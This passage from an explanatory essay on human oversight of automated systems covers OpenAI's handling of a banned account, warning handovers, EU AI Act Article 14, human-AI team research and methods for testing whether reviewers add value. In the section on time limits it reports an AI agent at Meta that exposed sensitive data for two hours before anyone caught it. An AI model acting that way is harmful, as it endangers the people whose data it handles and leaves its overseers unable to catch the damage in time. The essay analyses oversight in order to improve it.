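Staff apparently disagreed about the decision. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to contact the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. Edelson is a law firm that represents plaintiffs, so it is not a neutral source. But CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI has confirmed that staff considered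 a referral.

The shooting happened almost eight months after the reviewers banned the account, so they may have applied the threshold correctly when they judged in June that nothing was imminent. However, the threshold left no one responsible for a threat that was credible but not imminent. The ban enforced OpenAI's rules but did not address the danger to other people. Van Rootselaar kept using ChatGPT through other accounts, and OpenAI lost track of her even though it had just judged her dangerous enough to ban.

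There are good reasons for a high threshold. People use chatbots to write crime fiction, to vent their anger and to describe thoughts that frighten them. Some would stop asking for help if they expected the company to call the police. A mistaken referral can also be dangerous, as the armed response in Baltimore County shows.

Mistakes are likely because few flagged people go on to attack anyone. In a hypothetical example, a company's reviewers see 100,000 flagged accounts a year, and five belong to people who will attack someone.

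| Referral rule | Future attackers referred, of 5 | Other people referred | Share of referrals that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: 20% of attackers and 0.01% of others | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| Lenient: 80% of attackers and 1% of others | 4 | 1,000 | 0.4% |

Under the lenient rule, the company refers three more attackers and 990 more people who would never have hurt anyone, or 330 for each additional attacker. Whether that is worthwhile depends largely on what the police do next. If every referral sends armed officers to someone's door, the lenient rule could cause a lot of harm. If an officer first checks whether the police already know the person and whether there are guns in the home, most referrals could end there. The police would have information that the company lacks, so together they could judge the threat better than either could alone. That advantage disappears if the company refers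 only the cases it can already show to be imminent. People who value privacy may still reasonably object that even a brief check leaves a police record of something a person typed in private.

OpenAI has since changed its position. O'Leary, an OpenAI executive, said the company would report the same account to the police if it found it now, according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*. The statement followed a meeting with Canadian ministers, who called it disappointing.

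Judging one account is a weak test of the new policy when everyone knows what its owner did. A better test would be to give reviewers a large sample of accounts that OpenAI banned in the same period, without identifying Van Rootselaar's, and count how many they would refer to the police. If they referred hers and only a few others, the old threshold was probably too strict. If they referred thousands of others as well, the company would have to show that the police could handle them. Whatever the result, nobody can know whether a referral in June would have prevented the shooting in February.

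### What a working handover needs

Each warning should go to a named person. In Baltimore County, 15 people received the alert, and the principal acted on it although the procedure gave that decision to someone else. At Opana, the radar crew had the opposite problem and reached whichever officer happened to be in the building. An organisation can avoid both problems by naming one person to decide on each warning, naming a deputy in case that person is away, and telling everyone else who that is. Others can still see the warning, as long as they know whom to call if they disagree.

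The recipient also needs the authority to act and enough knowledge to use it. The observers at Nahal Oz could raise an alarm but could not put the tank crews on standby. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) makes a related point about AI agents in banks. Someone reviewing a flagged decision about a customer has to know whether it was discriminatory or just a defensible judgement, and being good at sorting alerts doesn't prepare them to tell. Authority should cover small precautions as well as drastic action, because a recipient who can only start a full emergency response or do nothing will usually do nothing. When Target's team in Bangalore passed on its alert, the people who received it could have investigated with little effort.

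A time limit prevents a warning from waiting indefinitely, but the organisation also has to decide what happens when the limit expires. On the *Vincennes*, the aircraft's approach set the limit, and the captain treated continued uncertainty as a reason to fire. For most security alerts, it would be safer to send an unanswered warning to the deputy. The limit should depend on how quickly harm can occur. Srikumar and Nguyen describe an AI agent inside Meta that exposed sensitive data for two hours before anyone caught it, so a daily review would have been far too slow. A threat that is credible but not imminent needs a set date for a second review. A second review of the account that OpenAI banned, a month later, might have included a search for new accounts.

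The sender also needs confirmation that the warning arrived. If a warning has to go through four handovers, and each succeeds 95% of the time, it reaches the end of the chain only 81% of the time. If each sender tries once more when no confirmation comes, and the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, the figure rises to 99%. The improvement will be smaller if the second attempt can fail for the same reason as the first, such as the recipient being at breakfast, so the sender should try the deputy instead. Cancellations need confirmation too. If the principal at Kenwood had been required to acknowledge the cancellation, the safety office would have noticed by about 7:10 that no reply had come, and could have telephoned.

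Confirming that a warning was received does not check whether it is true. The adviser on the *Vincennes* heard the report of a descent correctly and passed it on promptly, but the aircraft was above 12,000 feet and still climbing. He would have seen this if the procedure had required him to read the altitude from his own console before repeating the report.

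## What counts as effective human oversight

Human oversight is effective when the person supervising the system improves outcomes. It is only nominal when that person is present and formally in charge but their judgement adds nothing, which can happen even if the organisation has named the right person for every warning.

Australia's Robodebt scheme had only nominal human oversight. Between 2016 and 2019, it compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with their tax records and generated debt notices when the two differed. Employees were responsible for checking the notices, but many sent them out without a proper review because managers had set volume targets. The case appears in *TechDispatch #2/2025*, a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. The paper also lists mistaken assumptions about oversight, including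 the beliefs that supervisors have the authority to decide, know what to do and want to do it.

### Four conditions

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They argue that a supervisor is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

The supervisor needs causal power, the ability to change the system's behaviour or its effects. A broken stop button offers only what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. EDPS describes a similar case in Poland, where job-centre advisers could formally override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into categories, but some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

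Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what an intervention would achieve. Self-control means being able to choose an action and carry it out, which includes being able to stay attentive. A supervisor whose job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander lacks self-control in this sense, even though the fault lies with the job.

Finally, the supervisor needs fitting intentions, meaning they must want to reduce the risk. Robodebt's targets worked against this, and ordinary loyalty to an employer can too. EDPS cites experiments by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, some of whom saw recommendations from an AI system. Participants were no more inclined to follow a system designed to be fair than one that wasn't, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

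The reviewer in the earlier worked example received 1,020 alerts a day, which leaves 28 seconds for each in an eight-hour shift. If a proper check takes three minutes, the reviewer can check 160 alerts and has to guess about the other 860. The reviewer therefore lacks epistemic access for most of the queue, even if every relevant fact is a few clicks away.

Effective oversight requires more than the authority to intervene. Permission to disconnect a machine is little use if the reviewer never opens the alert about it. Six hours into a shift, the reviewer may be too tired to concentrate. If a manager counts closed alerts, the reviewer also has a reason to put clearing the queue ahead of protecting the network. Making it easier to disconnect machines would leave most of these problems unsolved.

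*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on design workshops, connects the four conditions with the quality of the supervisor's job. It recommends stimulating work, autonomy and a role that feels meaningful. These would probably help with attention and motivation, but they would not give the supervisor more time in an eight-hour shift.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is enough, because this varies with the situation. Their conditions can therefore show why the reviewer is failing, but not whether 160 careful checks a day are enough. That depends on which alerts the reviewer checks and how much harm results from leaving the others unchecked.

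### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, in fields such as biometrics, employment, education and migration. Many detectors in ordinary security centres probably fall outside these categories. The European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces the article as amended in July 2026.

Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

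- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- stop it safely.

These abilities are required "as appropriate and proportionate", so the details depend on the system.

Most of the list fits the conditions that Sterz and colleagues propose. Overriding and stopping a system require causal power and self-control, while understanding and interpreting it require epistemic access. They find little in the article that corresponds to fitting intentions, and note that it mentions understanding the system's output but not its input. The article doesn't mention workload either. A court might read a limit on workload into the requirement that people can "duly monitor" the system, but a provider could give everything on the list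 to a reviewer who has 28 seconds per alert.

The wording on automation bias is also modest. It requires only that people be able to stay aware of the tendency, but in the experiments described earlier, instructions and training did not prevent it. A warning on the screen might satisfy the text without changing anyone's decisions.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if they consider two checks disproportionate. A recital reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya says the two people may work for the same organisation and one may be the system's operator.

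Detroit's police chief admitted that his department's face recognition system was wrong 96% of the time (Green, 2021, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*). To see how much a second person can add, suppose a system with that error rate produces 100 matches, of which four are correct, and each verifier confirms 90% of correct matches and 20% of incorrect ones.

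| Who must confirm a match | Correct matches confirmed, of 4 | Incorrect matches confirmed, of 96 |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 3.6 | 19 |
| Two people, errors independent | 3.2 | 4 |
| Two people, half of mistaken confirmations shared | 3.2 | 11 |

A second verifier removes many false matches, but more than half of the confirmed matches are still wrong. The benefit shrinks if both people find the same lookalike convincing, or if each checks less carefully because the other is also checking. The article requires separate verification but doesn't bar the second person from knowing the first person's answer.

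The exceptions cover some of the uses where a false match does the most harm. Police are not obviously better than other people at judging whether a match is correct. Green cites a study of live face recognition in London in which officers judged matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Stand-alone high-risk systems, including biometric ones, must now comply from 2 December 2027, and high-risk AI built into products already covered by EU safety law from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

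### Do people and AI do better together?

A law that requires a person to supervise an AI system seems to rest on the assumption that the two together will make better decisions than the system alone. The EDPS considers this assumption mistaken. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest early test of it, a meta-analysis that combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023.

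On average, people working with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Giving analysts an AI assistant should therefore improve performance, while adding an analyst to an existing AI system may reduce it. Supervising a detector is usually the second case, so the right comparison is with the detector's performance alone.

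Whether combining people with AI improved performance depended heavily on which was better at the task alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In one study that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They were right 55% of the time alone, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. With pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

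Later work has qualified the meta-analysis's average result. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the meta-analysis found no overall gain or loss among studies from 2022 and 2023. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the meta-analysis's 74 papers and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. The typical experiment had one session, about 30 cases and no practice.

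When participants received explanations from the AI but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.3 standard deviations, although the uncertainty range included no gain. No experiment deliberately varied feedback, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. The pattern is still plausible, because an explanation helps people only if they can find out when it is wrong. Operators who rarely learn about missed threats are closer to the participants without feedback.

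Most of the experiments in the original analysis used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which writes text and produces images, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included AI alone, the combination did worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this too is only a correlation. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

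These averages can't show whether a particular detector needs a supervisor. Many of the experiments counted every mistake equally, but a security team may prefer ten extra false alarms to one missed attack. The averages also reveal little about rare failures outside the conditions an AI was built for, when a supervisor could be most valuable. Still, given these results, the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that adding a person makes a good detector safer.

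### When oversight protects a bad system

Green argues that rules requiring oversight can make matters worse. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on government algorithms. Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, some required officials to keep their discretion, and some called for "meaningful" oversight. In his view, nearly all of them relied on people to judge when an algorithm is wrong, which research suggests people do badly.

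If he is right, the rules are harmful as well as ineffective. An agency with an unreliable algorithm ought to improve it or stop using it. A rule that permits the algorithm as long as a person makes the final decision lets the agency keep using it as it is, while giving the public a false sense of security.

Green's main example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The court worried about errors and bias, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the software. Green replies that such software has a purpose only if it can change sentences, and it then needs to be good enough to do so.

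He also argues that oversight rules move blame downwards. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false face match, all three companies behind the technology blamed the way officers had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective and a commanding officer were disciplined. Those two officers could have investigated more carefully, but the chief and the companies had chosen to use a system that was usually wrong.

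The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the organisation and the technology.

The four conditions help separate fair blame from unfair blame. Sterz and colleagues argue that people are morally responsible for reducing a risk only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. The Patriot crews in Iraq had weak epistemic access because they had about a minute, a wrong classification and little independent evidence. The adviser on the *Vincennes* had the correct altitude on his own console, so criticism of him is easier to defend, although the stress of battle may have limited his self-control. An operator who ignored clear evidence and the manager who gave that operator 1,020 alerts can both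 be responsible.

Supervisors seem to notice when their role is only nominal. In an experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), people supervising a drone that crashed felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash if they had never had a meaningful choice. Feeling less responsible does not mean they were less responsible, but supervisors who feel that way may also stop trying.

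### Replies to Green

One reply to Green's criticism of human oversight is that people catch some errors that even a better algorithm would miss. Green cites an evaluation of child-welfare software in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of its mistakes. Benign triggers in network security are another example, since an analyst can often explain one with a phone call. Sterz and colleagues read the research on oversight as mixed, while Green sees consistent failure. He would keep human judgement, but he wants agencies to show evidence that a proposed form of oversight works, and to get public approval, before they use an algorithm for serious decisions.

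Oversight also gives people someone to appeal to. European data protection law gives them a right to human intervention in some automated decisions. Green objects that an appeal comes after the harm, can be slow, and depends on people having the knowledge and means to make one. But an appeal can bring new evidence. Someone whom a camera has confused with a wanted man can show a passport, which gives the reviewer more information than the match alone. In threat detection, though, appeals correct only false alarms, because nobody appeals against a missed attack.

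A third reply is that someone should have to answer for each decision. Having to explain a decision can make people more careful, but Sterz and colleagues warn that it can also discourage them from overriding the system. If reviewers must write a report only when they override the system, agreeing becomes the safe choice. An organisation could reduce this effect by asking reviewers to explain a random sample of all their decisions.

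These replies are good reasons to keep people involved, but they don't justify a rule that requires only a person's presence. Green also raises an objection that no measurement of the reviewers can answer. He points out that perfect reviewers could make an unjust system harder to oppose, because better face recognition can still be unacceptable surveillance.

### One override rate, three reviewers

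Even when a system is acceptable in principle, an organisation has to find out whether its reviewers help. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist can confirm that an override button exists. Organisations may be tempted to also count how often reviewers press it.

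Several of the documents that Green examined encourage judging oversight by how often people override the algorithm, because they warn that a decision may count as fully automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. But suppose an AI gives 1,000 verdicts of "threat" or "harmless", 40 of them wrong, and three reviewers each override 50. All three have an override rate of 5%, however many of the 40 errors each one corrected.

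| Reviewer | Wrong verdicts corrected | Right verdicts overturned | Wrong decisions at the end | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 0 | 0 | 40 | – |
| Careful reviewer | 36 | 14 | 18 | 72% |
| Useless reviewer | 25 | 25 | 40 | 50% |
| Reviewer who overrides at random | 2 | 48 | 86 | 4% |

The careful reviewer cuts the number of errors by more than half. The useless one corrects 25 errors but adds another 25, and the random one more than doubles the total. A target for the override rate would be even less helpful if the AI improved. If only one verdict in 1,000 were wrong, a reviewer who still overrode 50 of the 1,000 would be mistaken at least 49 times.

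The three reviewers differ in override accuracy, the share of their overrides that were right. If missed attacks and false alarms are equally bad, review helps only when override accuracy exceeds 50%. If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, overriding "harmless" verdicts is worthwhile when more than one in 11 of those overrides is right. The "useless" reviewer would then help a lot if all 50 overrides were of "harmless" verdicts, because the 25 attacks caught would far outweigh the 25 false alarms. An organisation should therefore calculate override accuracy separately for each kind of verdict.

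Override accuracy, the share of a reviewer's overrides that are correct, doesn't count the errors the reviewer accepts. If a system makes 40 errors, a reviewer who overrides one obvious mistake and accepts everything else scores 100% and leaves 39 errors in place. To find those errors, the organisation also has to examine the verdicts the reviewer accepted.

### Finding the errors that reviewers accept

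Inserting test cases, like the fake weapons in airport X-ray images, is the most direct way to test reviewers, because the organisation already knows the right answer. For an AI that gives verdicts, the tests should include attacks that it appears to have cleared, as in Bono's phishing experiment. Small numbers of tests can mislead. A reviewer who catches 18 of 20 scores 90%, but their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. Catching 90 of 100 narrows the range to about 82% to 95%. It may take a year to collect enough tests to judge one person, but pooled results can be used to judge a team much sooner.

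Inserted cases reveal only the kinds of error that somebody thought to insert. A blind second review can find other kinds, because another person judges a random sample of real cases without seeing the AI's verdict or the first reviewer's decision. If the second reviewer examined 100 of the 950 verdicts that the random reviewer accepted, the sample would contain about four errors. A sample of the same size would contain no errors about 64% of the time for the careful reviewer and about 19% of the time for the useless reviewer, so one clean sample is only weak evidence of good work.

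Agreement between two reviewers doesn't show that they are accurate. Two people who each call 5% of alerts malicious at random will agree about 90% of the time, because both call most alerts harmless. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their automated meta-analysis, where a second AI agent checked the first one's work and both could have made similar errors. When reviewers disagree, someone has to investigate further, for example by asking the owner of the machine. A few cases where they agree are also worth investigating.

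The time a reviewer spends on each decision is easy to record and can reveal a purely nominal check. A reviewer who usually decides in ten seconds isn't reading logs that take at least a minute to open. A longer time doesn't prove that the reviewer is checking properly, since they may be confused, interrupted or away from the desk. The minimum time needed also depends on the question. EDPS notes that it takes less time to confirm that a photograph shows someone driving than to judge whether the driver is breaking the law. If a manager makes the minimum a rule, reviewers will probably leave each alert open for that long and then agree with it.

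An organisation can test whether human review is worth having by comparing the detector alone, people alone and the two together on the same kinds of cases, as Vaccaro and colleagues did across experiments. A security centre with a stock of test cases already has the detector's verdict on each, so it could show some analysts the alerts with those verdicts and others the alerts without them, then count misses and false alarms separately. It would have to repeat the test after a major update, because the new version will make different mistakes and the analysts will have learned to catch the old ones.
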